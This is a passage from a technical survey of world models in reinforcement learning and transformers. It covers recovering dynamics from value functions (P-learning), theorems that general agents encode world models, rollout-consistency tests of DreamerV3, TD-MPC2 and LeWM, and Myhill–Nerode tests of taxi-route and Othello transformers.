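How much an agent can leave out also depends on the actions it plans with. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, define bisimulation for skills, which are policies that run for several steps. Two histories may share a group if the same skills are available, each skill earns the same expected discounted reward before it ends, and each has the same discounted probability of ending in each group. They prove that when an agent plans with longer skills made by joining the original ones, the coarsest such grouping is at least as coarse as before, because the planner no longer needs to know what happens in between. In experiments, they limited the information in the latent state by adding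 noise, which, as in VIBES, pushes the encoder towards the coarsest grouping. They compared skills of 5 to 20 steps in two simulated mazes, and as the limit tightened, planning with short skills failed first. For a four-legged robot, latent states for 20-step skills carried at most 56 bits and those for 5-step skills at most 121, yet a separate network could recover the robot's position more accurately from the 20-step states (R² = 0.98 against 0.90). The latent states for longer skills had dropped much of the information about joint angles and velocities, which the skill itself controls. The theorem assumes that longer skills are combinations of shorter ones, but this was not guaranteed in the experiments because the models learned their skills separately. On six navigation and manipulation tasks from the OGBench benchmark, the method succeeded in 60% of attempts on average without learning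 a value function, compared with 71% for HIQL, the best of six methods that learn policies directly.

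## When value functions determine the dynamics (2025–2026)

A model can give the right values and have the wrong dynamics, as the altered three-state model does. The converse question is how many value functions a model must get right before its dynamics must also be right. The set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions to the test. Many agents already face a test of this kind in training, because developers often train one agent on many goals, each with its own reward function, and the agent learns action values for every goal without learning a model. Letcher and colleagues ask when those action values are compatible with only one set of transitions.

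### Solving the Bellman equation for the transitions

Planning takes the rewards and transitions as known and computes Q. Letcher and colleagues take the rewards, the policy and Q as known and compute the transitions. In their setting the agent receives the reward r(s′,g) on arriving at s′, where g is the goal. The total worth of arriving at s′ is then

M(s′,g) = r(s′,g) + γ V(s′,g),

where V(s′,g) is the value of continuing from s′ with the agent's policy for that goal. By the Bellman equation, an action value is the average of this worth over the possible next states:

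Q(s,a,g) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) M(s′,g).

Now treat M as a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each state. For each state and action, the equations for all the goals form one linear system,

M P(s,a) = Q(s,a),

where P(s,a) is the list of unknown probabilities and Q(s,a) is the list of action values, one for each goal.

In the switch example without the lamp, the states are x = 0, x = 1 and u, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.9 on arrival. Arriving at x = 1 and then acting optimally is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Arriving at x = 0 gives no reward, but the next action can lead to x = 1, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Arriving at u is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9. The action "switch" at x = 1 has a Q-value of 9, which is consistent with arriving at either x = 0 or u. The same is true of "stay" at x = 0 and of both actions at u. Each of these four state-action pairs could lead to either state, so 16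 deterministic models satisfy every equation, and only one of them is correct.

A second reward that pays 1 on arrival at u and nothing elsewhere removes the ambiguity. No action leads from x = 0 or x = 1 to u, so arriving at either is worth 0 under this reward, while arriving at u is worth 10.

| Reward | Worth of arriving at x = 0 | Worth of arriving at x = 1 | Worth of arriving at u |
|---|---|---|---|
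| First (0, 1 and 0.9) | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Second (1 at u only) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The columns are now (9,0), (10,0) and (9,10). "Switch" at x = 1 has the Q-values (9,0), which match only the column for x = 0, and the true model is the only deterministic model left.

### Distinct columns and full rank

In a deterministic process, the Q-values of an action equal one column of M, so the nearest column identifies the next state as long as no two columns are the same. Letcher and colleagues prove that almost any single reward function is enough, in the sense that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of reward functions. The first reward above is an exception. If u's reward were 0.91 instead of 0.9, its column would be 9.1 and the one reward function would suffice. In practice, one can therefore add a little random noise to the rewards before training.

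Random transitions are harder to determine, because the Q-values are then a weighted average of several columns, and different mixtures can have the same average even if all the columns differ. With columns 9, 10 and 9.1, a Q-value of 9.1 fits arriving at u with certainty, but it also fits a 90% chance of x = 0 and a 10% chance of x = 1. To exclude this, M needs full rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. That takes at least as many goals as states, or one fewer if one also uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the two rewards and this extra condition determine even random transitions.

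The table lists conditions that Letcher and colleagues prove sufficient. "Generic" means almost any choice of that many reward functions.

| Process | Rewards that determine the transitions |
|---|---|
| Finite and deterministic | One generic reward |
| Finite, with at most N possible next states for each action, all of them known in advance | N − 1 generic rewards |
| The same, but without knowing which states are possible | 2N − 1 generic rewards |
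| Finite, with any transitions | As many generic rewards as there are states |
| Continuous and deterministic | A reward for entering each small ball that overlaps the state space, with the episode ending on entry, or a finite set of bell-shaped rewards |
| Continuous and random, with the same policy for every goal | Bell-shaped rewards centred on every point of some open region, or the ball rewards |

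In a deterministic process, the ball rewards distinguish any two states because some ball contains the first and not the second. Arriving at the first gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Arriving at the second has a value of at most γ, because the agent can enter the ball one step later at the earliest. The finite set of bell-shaped rewards can be impractically large, but 2d + 1 of them suffice in d dimensions if the agent follows one policy for all goals and its value functions are real-analytic. For random transitions in continuous spaces, the question remains open when the policy varies with the goal, as it normally does.

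M can also lose full rank by coincidence. The most common training set-up has one goal for each state and gives a reward only for reaching that state. With these rewards, M has full rank for almost every set of policies and for all but finitely many discount factors. In one exceptional process, three states are all reachable from one another in a single step, and the policies for two of the goals are poor and can get stuck in the wrong state. M then loses full rank only at a discount factor of 1/√2 (about 0.71). This coincidence cannot happen if the agent follows the same policy for every goal.

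In practice, Q-values contain errors. Let ε be the largest total error, summed over the goals, in the Q-values of any state and action. Let Δ be the smallest total difference between two columns, and m the number of actions. Choosing the nearest column gives the right next state if ε < Δ / (2(1 + γm)). This formula follows from the paper's proof. The printed theorem multiplies by 1 + γm instead of dividing, which would contradict the paper's own proof that no method is always right once ε reaches Δ/2. With the two rewards above, Δ is 1, so the method tolerates errors of up to about 0.18. With the single reward that gives 0.91 at u, Δ is only 0.1 and the limit is about 0.018. So although a generic reward determines the model in principle, recovering the model in practice may require very accurate Q-values.

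### P-learning

*P-learning* is the method that Letcher and colleagues use to find the transitions. Q-learning adjusts Q until it agrees with the observed transitions, whereas P-learning holds Q fixed and adjusts the transitions until they agree with Q. For a finite process, it repeats the update

P(s,a) ← P(s,a) − α Mᵀ( M P(s,a) − Q(s,a) ),

where α is a small step size. The updates converge to

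M⁺ Q(s,a) + (I − M⁺M) P₀(s,a),

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that have none, I is the identity matrix, and P₀ is the starting guess. When M has full rank, the second term is zero and the answer doesn't depend on the guess. Otherwise, the second term carries over from the guess whatever the equations leave undetermined.

Taking "stay" at x = 0 always leads back to x = 0. For this case, the table lists the final probabilities of x = 0, x = 1 and u, in that order, when the updates start from a guess of one third for each state. The third reward is 1 on every arrival, so every state has a value of 10 and the equation for this reward only requires the probabilities to add up to 1.

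| Rewards | Plain updates | Updates restricted to valid probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| First and second | 0.47, 0.48, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First, second and third | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

With one reward, the plain updates barely change the guess, but the result still reproduces the Q-value of 9 exactly. Its entries add up to only 0.96, because the plain update does not force them to form a probability distribution. Letcher's group therefore also gives a version that moves the result to the nearest valid distribution after each update. In the example, that version needs only two rewards.

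For larger processes, P-learning trains a neural network as the model. It estimates each update from two independent next states sampled from that model, which avoids a bias like the one Voelcker and colleagues found in value-aware losses.

P-learning finds the model that best fits an agent's Q-function. Letcher and colleagues prove that almost any Q-function, even one from a half-trained agent, determines a single best-fitting model when there are at least as many goals as states. If the Q-function is wrong, that model can be wrong too.

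### Models extracted from trained agents

Letcher's group first tested the theory in a Four Rooms grid with 68 cells and four actions. They trained networks to predict Q-values for several goal cells and extracted a model from the Q-values. They then used the model to plan for two new tasks, in which the agent had to reach a target while avoiding cells that ended the episode without reward.

| Version of the grid | Training goals | Return of the planned policy on the new tasks |
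|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy (half of all moves turn 90 degrees to one side) | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting (four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room) | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

In the deterministic grid, the model extracted from a reward with added noise, as the theorem recommends, had no errors. The windy result also agrees with the theory, since each move has at most five possible outcomes and the researchers gave the extraction program a list of them. Extraction in the teleporting grid worked better than the theory guarantees. Each teleporting cell has 16 possible destinations, so a guarantee requires 31 goals if that limit is known and 68 if it isn't. The extraction program used the fact that probabilities can't be negative, which the theorems don't use, and this may explain part of the difference.

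Two further tests used continuous, deterministic tasks that the guarantees don't cover. In Reacher, which has a two-jointed arm, the agent trained on only four goals, each a fingertip position, although the state also includes joint speeds. The Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. The model was likely accurate because training makes Q agree with its own estimate one real step later, so the real transitions can nearly satisfy the Bellman equation long before Q is accurate.

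Letcher and colleagues then trained policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were close to optimal at reaching a fingertip position twice as far away as any training goal, a target pair of joint angles, and a target pair of joint speeds. The speed result is the most surprising because no training reward depended on speed, though the values did, since an arm's speed affects where it will be next.

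The low model error is weaker evidence than the success in planning. The extraction network predicts the change in state and initially predicts almost none, which is already a good guess for an arm that moves only slightly in one step. Four goals may leave part of the dynamics undetermined, and the network's initial prediction would then fill in that part.

The same doubt applies to Mountain Car. Letcher's group trained one agent on four positions and another on four speeds, and extracted a model from each. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other, in squared error, than to the true dynamics. The group sees this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But both extractions used the same network design and a similar starting guess, so their shared errors could come from the method.

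To see whether better agents contain better models, the researchers trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, ten times each. Agents with higher returns almost always had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. Their models were also better for planning towards new goals, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Larger networks could improve both the agent's return and its Q-values, so these correlations don't establish that a better model causes better performance, and they come from a single task.

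### Models implied by capable behaviour

An agent's choices contain less information than its Q-values, but they can also determine the dynamics if the agent is good at enough tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for a finite process with fixed transition probabilities, where the agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent follows a deterministic policy that depends on a goal. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "eventually reach state s, then take action a and land in s′", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

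The proof uses goals that act as bets. In the switch-and-lamp process without u, suppose the goal concerns the next 100 times the agent chooses "stay" at x = 1 with the lamp off. An agent that begins with "stay" succeeds if the lamp comes on at most r of those times. An agent that begins with "switch" succeeds if it comes on more than r times. The best first action is "switch" for small r and "stay" once r reaches 50. An observer who gives the agent this goal for each r can see where its first action changes, and so learn that the lamp comes on about half the time.

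An agent that sometimes fails may change its choice at the wrong r, so the estimate has an error. For a true probability p, it is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a coin toss and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.07 at n = 101 and 0.007 at n = 10,001. With δ = 0.5, it is 0.1 at n = 101. The bound may be too loose to guarantee that rare transitions are captured at all. If p is 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is 0.0045 even for a perfect agent, which is several times larger than p.

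Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state need not encode any transition probabilities. To choose well, it only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, and many different sets of probabilities give the same ranking.

In an experiment with a random process of 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. Their choices still yielded a fairly accurate model. Its average error was lower for agents that could handle longer goals, and it fell with goal length at about the rate the theorem predicts.

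The main dispute is over what it means for an agent to contain a model. The theorem would apply even to an agent that was a giant table listing the best action for every history and goal. One could extract the dynamics by querying the table, although it never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one, for example to plan. Their conclusion that there is no "model-free" route to general agents therefore concerns what an agent must learn and leaves open how it computes its actions.

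The theorem also requires the agent to be competent at many goals. Letcher and colleagues calculate the number as the depth of the goals times the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is about 1.8 million for the 68-cell grid and goals of depth 100. Many of these goals concern details that a particular task would never involve, such as how often the lamp comes on. The theorem is thus compatible with the freedom that value equivalence allows, because that freedom depends on a narrow set of purposes.

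*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, that the agent acts deterministically and that it observes the whole state. For an agent that acts randomly, the proof requires δ to be below one half. Some limit is necessary because an agent that tosses a coin to choose its first action, and then carries out the bet as well as possible, succeeds half the time whatever r is. That is always at least half the best possible probability, and the agent doesn't need to know how often the lamp comes on. With δ = 0.1 and 100 trials, the bound on the error for a transition with probability one half is about 0.08.

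Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A goal such as "at most 50 of 100" gives the agent a choice among an enormous number of exact sequences, and an agent might fail at such goals while handling simpler ones. A second theorem uses only goals that offer a choice between two sequences, and the error still shrinks towards zero as the sequences get longer.

### Separating families of tests

Similar questions arise when the aim is to merge states instead of recovering transitions. In *Universal Decision Learners*, which describes decision problems using category theory, Mahadevan (2026) points out that merging states with equal V*, such as u and x = 0, need not give a bisimulation. Recovering the bisimulation groups requires either recording the rewards and transitions one step ahead or using a *separating family*, a set of tests in which any two states that aren't bisimilar get different results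 on at least one.

Mahadevan suggests the values of every relevant policy as such a family, but these aren't enough with a single reward. The two states that lead into the earlier loops with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 have the same value under every policy, yet they aren't bisimilar. Letcher and colleagues prove more generally that when a state can lead to any of three such loops, then for any single reward function, the values of all policies at all discount factors together don't determine the transitions. With these three rewards, moving equal amounts of probability from the two outer loops to the middle one doesn't change any value. Different policies add no information because the loops offer no choices, unlike the processes in which PVE determines the dynamics.

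A second reward solves the problem. If the loops give the squares of the first rewards, 0, 0.25 and 1, then arriving at them is worth 0, 2.5 and 10. An even chance of the two outer loops is worth 5, compared with 2.5 for the middle loop. The value under the first reward depends only on the average outcome, while the value under the second also depends on how spread out the outcomes are. The conjunctions in Deng and Feng's tests serve the same purpose, since running one test on two copies of a state gives the average of a square.

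These results all assume a given set of states. M has a column for each state, P-learning requires each state's reward and value, and the goals of Richens and colleagues refer to states by name. None of the theorems shows how an encoder should group observations into states. If two states have identical columns, the values determine only the total probability of reaching the pair. For example, if the lamp is restored and the rewards and policies ignore it, the columns for lamp on and lamp off are equal. The three rewards in the P-learning example would then determine every probability of moving between the groups of the coarsest bisimulation, but not how often the lamp comes on, which the frozen-lamp model gets wrong.

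Adding rewards that depend on the lamp would also determine that probability, but it would change which states an encoder may merge. If each state has its own goal, with a reward for being in that state, then any two states differ in reward for some goal, so no two are bisimilar when all the goals are considered together. An encoder that preserves the rewards for every goal must therefore keep all the states distinct, as state sufficiency requires.

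## Testing trained models against the true dynamics (2024–2026)

Letcher and colleagues could check the models they extracted because they had the simulators the agents had trained in. With a simulator, researchers can test any latent model by running it alongside the real process. In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three well-known world models this way against their definition of a faithful model.

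The definition covers deterministic processes that the agent sees through observations, such as camera images. The code z_t summarises everything the agent has observed and done up to time t. A model is faithful if, after some number of initial steps, any two runs with states s and s′ and codes z and z′ satisfy

ĝ(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}, and

z_t = z′_u only if s_t = s′_u, for any times t and u,

where ĝ is the latent transition model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call the first condition dynamics equivariance. It is transition consistency for a process without randomness. The second condition is state sufficiency. The initial steps let the encoder collect what one observation doesn't show, such as the speed of a pendulum.

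Suppose the lamp in the switch example alternates between on and off, so the process is deterministic. A model that leaves out the lamp still groups the states by a bisimulation, but it is not faithful because each code represents two true states.

By forbidding this merger, the definition makes the model reusable, because any new reward on the true states is also a function of the code. However, the model must represent the whole state, including distractors. It may also represent more than the state. For example, an encoder that records the state and the number of steps taken so far is faithful, although the step count affects nothing.

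### Rollout consistency and state probes

Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how nearly a model satisfies the first condition. The test encodes the start of a recorded episode, steps the latent model forward H times with the recorded actions, and compares the result with the encoding of the real episode after H steps. Over many episodes,

LRC(H) = 1 − (squared error of the predicted codes) / (squared deviation of the real codes from their mean).

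A perfect model scores 100%, and a model that does no better than always predicting the average code scores 0%.

Scores usually fall as H grows, because each step starts from the previous prediction, including its error. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) analyses a latent model that adds an error of at most ε at each step and multiplies existing errors by at most L. After k steps the error is at most ε(1 + L + … + L^{k−1}). With ε = 0.01 and 30 steps, this bound is 0.10 for L = 0.9, 0.30 for L = 1 and 1.64 for L = 1.1.

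A high LRC doesn't show that a model is useful, since a collapsed encoder's codes can be easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train probes, small separate networks that predict physical quantities such as angles and speeds from the frozen latent state. They express a probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control network trained on shuffled answers, so a score near 100% means the probe recovered almost nothing. Accurate decoding is evidence of state sufficiency but doesn't prove it, since a probe can do well on average even if a few states share a code.

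In one test without a learned model, they showed how these measures can disagree. A planner controlled a version of CartPole that starts with the pole hanging down, using the true simulator to predict the results of its actions. They then added noise to one component at a time.

| Where they added noise | State decoding | LRC over 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions, with the true state as the code | Perfect | Falls | Falls with LRC |
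| Transitions, with the state scrambled by an invertible function | Perfect for a nonlinear probe, poor for a linear one | Falls | Falls with LRC |
| Encoder, with exact transitions | High | Collapses | Can stay high |

With noisy transitions, a nonlinear probe detects no problem even though the plans get worse. A linear probe can also indicate a failure when no information is missing, as it did with the scrambled state before noise was added. With a noisy encoder, LRC overstates the harm to planning, because a 30-step prediction magnifies a small error in the starting code, while the planner starts again from a new observation at every decision.

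LRC also assumes the process is deterministic. In the original example, where the lamp is random, suppose a perfect model encodes x and the lamp as two numbers, each equally often 0 or 1. The model predicts x exactly, but its best prediction for the lamp is 1/2, which is no better than always predicting the average. This perfect model therefore has an LRC of only 50%.

### Solving tasks with inaccurate predictions

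The three systems differ in how they train the latent state. DreamerV3 reconstructs its observations and predicts rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards and values but does not reconstruct observations. LeWM uses no rewards and learns only to predict its next latent state, with a penalty that prevents collapse. After training, a planner searches LeWM's model for actions that lead close to a goal.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained the three systems on three simple simulated tasks. The physical state consists of three numbers in Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, five in CartPole and six in Reacher. Each system learned each task once from the true state and once from camera images, with four random seeds for each, for 72 models in all. They tested the models on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

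DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, trained from images, reached high rewards even though their latent predictions were inaccurate, sometimes after only a few steps. The table gives LRC over ten steps on CartPole. In the last column, the encoder received the true velocities along with the images.

| System | True state | Images | Images and velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
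| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Missing velocities are part of the explanation. Across the tasks, the probes' errors were 0–7% of the control's for positions in most conditions, but 3–22% for velocities. Supplying the velocities helped TD-MPC2 a great deal. It didn't help DreamerV3, possibly because the velocities reach the part of its latent model that processes observations but not the part that predicts ahead.

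LeWM had the opposite mismatch, with accurate predictions but low reward. Its LRC from images was 96.7%, but its return on CartPole was only 151, compared with 757 from the true state and a maximum of about 1,000. Adding the velocities raised the return only to 178. Swinging the pole up takes much longer than ten steps, so a model can predict well over ten steps and still be too inaccurate for the whole plan.

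In another experiment, LeWM received the true CartPole state transformed by zero to three layers of an invertible nonlinear function. The transformation lost no information, but LeWM solved the task only with zero or one layer. Some of the difficulty with images therefore comes from undoing a complicated encoding of the state.

He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was most accurate for the policy that had produced its data, so testing with random actions could understate a model's accuracy on its own behaviour. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the tests on each model's own trajectories, LRC was the same or lower in every case except LeWM on Reacher from images.

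### TD-MPC2 without its reward, value and policy heads

TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead and relies on a learned value function beyond that. To test its latent dynamics alone, the researchers removed the networks ("heads") that predict rewards, values and actions. A new planner used the frozen dynamics to predict the results of different actions, decoded physical states from those predictions with a probe, and chose the actions whose predicted states were closest to a goal.

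Models trained on true states recovered their normal return of about 900 on Pendulum and CartPole, but only when the planner looked at least 20 to 50 steps ahead. Models trained on images levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, looking one step ahead was enough for a return of about 950.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that the heads compensate for inaccurate dynamics. The experiment supports this, but some of the lost return may come from the new planner's probes, which can fail when a predicted latent state is unlike any that the encoder produces.

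They also tested one large TD-MPC2 model that others had trained on 30 tasks from true states. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC over 30 steps was −0.11 (p = 0.56), not significantly different from zero. On most of the tasks with a walking figure, the model had nearly the maximum reward but an LRC close to zero. LRC tended to be lower on tasks with larger states. Because the comparison is between tasks, it doesn't show whether improving a model's LRC on one task would improve its reward there.

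### When low consistency is a defect

Kim judges a latent state by whether it contains the information its use requires, so low LRC is not necessarily a fault in a model meant only to preserve values. For example, the altered three-state model fails the consistency test when the agent stays at x = 1, yet it assigns every deterministic policy its true value.

This defence applies less well to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider include both among the systems that train their predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next observation, so a low LRC means they miss one of their own training targets. Their predictions still don't have to be accurate over 30 steps if the planner looks only three steps ahead and the value function is good. The inaccuracy becomes a problem when someone uses the model for a new reward or plans further ahead.

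A model can also fail by the standard of value equivalence itself. If a model gave every deterministic policy its true value, the best policy in the model would also be best in the real process. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) froze the world models of five trained agents and trained a new policy from scratch inside each. The table gives the scores in the real game, where the possible range is −21 to 21.

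| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The models failed even though the task and its reward hadn't changed. Either they gave the wrong values to many policies, or training inside them didn't find the policies that were best within them. Each result comes from a single training seed, but the pattern was similar on the 26 Atari100K games, where the new policies did worse on 22 to 26 games, depending on which of the four agents was tested.

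Lu and colleagues suggest that the models are useful mainly for policies close to the current one, because the agent keeps correcting them with new data. When they froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue learning, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse but Simulus did not, so the lack of new data explains only part of the gap. They also saw the ball vanish or change direction for no reason in the predicted images. An extra training loss on the ball's pixels improved the scores of new policies for four of the five models, although the best average was only −1.0.

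### Vafa's tests for sequence models

LRC requires access to the latent states and a separate latent transition model, which an ordinary language model doesn't have. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that uses only the probabilities a sequence model assigns to the next token. The test assumes that the true process is a finite automaton, meaning that it has a finite number of states and that, in each state, a token either leads to one next state or is illegal.

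A model can pass a test of whether its next token is legal without tracking the state at all. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (2024) gives the example of a version of Connect-4 in which play continues until the board is full. With seven columns of 1,000 rows, guessing a column at random gives a legal move in more than 99% of states.

They therefore use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata. In the smallest automaton for a process, any two distinct states differ in which sequences of tokens can legally follow. This is the deterministic counterpart of the coarsest bisimulation, with legality in place of reward. It suggests checking for two errors:

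- The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state. The model fails if it accepts a continuation after one of them that it rejects after the other.
- The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the model identifies, and precision is the share of the differences in the model that are real.

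A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and the turns in between, such as "north" or "south-west". The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on a map with altered distances, and random walks. The random-walk data contained 91 million sequences. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

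| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection found by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered distances | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no model was perfect. The models trained on either kind of shortest path made both errors. The random-walk model almost always distinguished different states, but for half of the states it treated two routes to the same place as leading to different places. In latent-model terms, its behaviour depended on irrelevant differences between the routes.

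These errors mattered when the taxi had to leave its route. The shortest-path model produced valid routes 99% of the time. That rate fell to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of the model's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

### Disagreement over the taxi map

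Vafa and colleagues concluded that the random-walk model had an incoherent map of Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that model's internal activity and found a largely accurate map. For each intersection, they computed the average activity when the taxi was there. By comparing new activity with these averages, they could identify the taxi's intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. In 200 test scenes, when they replaced the activity pattern for one intersection with that for another, the model chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time.

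They also checked the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model's activity after both routes identified the correct shared intersection. The errors arose during long continuations. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal space. Far from the goal on a long ride, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signals for other intersections interfere with it. When they moved the destinations further away without changing the routes, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the model still represented the starting intersection correctly.

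A low compression score may therefore mean that the model fails to track the state afterwards, rather than that it gives equal states different codes. This explanation may be incomplete, because strengthening the signal for the true position raised compression only from 0.524 to 0.691. The model also still made illegal moves, so an accurate internal map does not make the routes reliable.

The evidence from chess is less favourable to probes. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games and played each against an opponent that chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games, but the opponent provoked illegal replies from every model. Probes could often recover the board from the last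 layer, but in most models the recovered board did not seem to influence the next move. In one type of attack on the models trained on large datasets, at least 80% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board the probe recovered.

Beckmann and colleagues, by contrast, changed the model's moves by editing its activity in a middle layer. The two results are compatible, because the information a probe finds in the last layer may not be what the model used earlier. Testing whether the model uses information requires an intervention, because a probe shows only that the information is present.

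Self-prediction appears to help with the taxi task. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. On the random-walk data, adding self-prediction raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under random detours from 85% to 95%. They also prove that if both predictions are exact, the internal state contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. Like the auxiliary-task theorem, this result relies on a second signal in addition to self-prediction, in this case next-token prediction.

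### Reusing a sequence model on new tasks

State sufficiency should make a model easy to reuse. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning models on small datasets in which the answer depended only on the true state. They then checked whether the models gave the same answers for equal states and different answers for different states.

A transformer pretrained to predict legal moves on 20 million games of the board game Othello scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining didn't improve either score. The trained models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. This resembles partition refinement stopped at its starting partition, with legal moves in place of rewards.

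They also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law for each of five sets of solar systems. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the input format, which represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training sequences to make long predictions stable. With a long history of positions as input, the transformer learned to fit an ellipse and continue it. When they restricted the input to the most recent positions, which are enough to determine the planet's position and velocity, it learned to represent the gravitational force.
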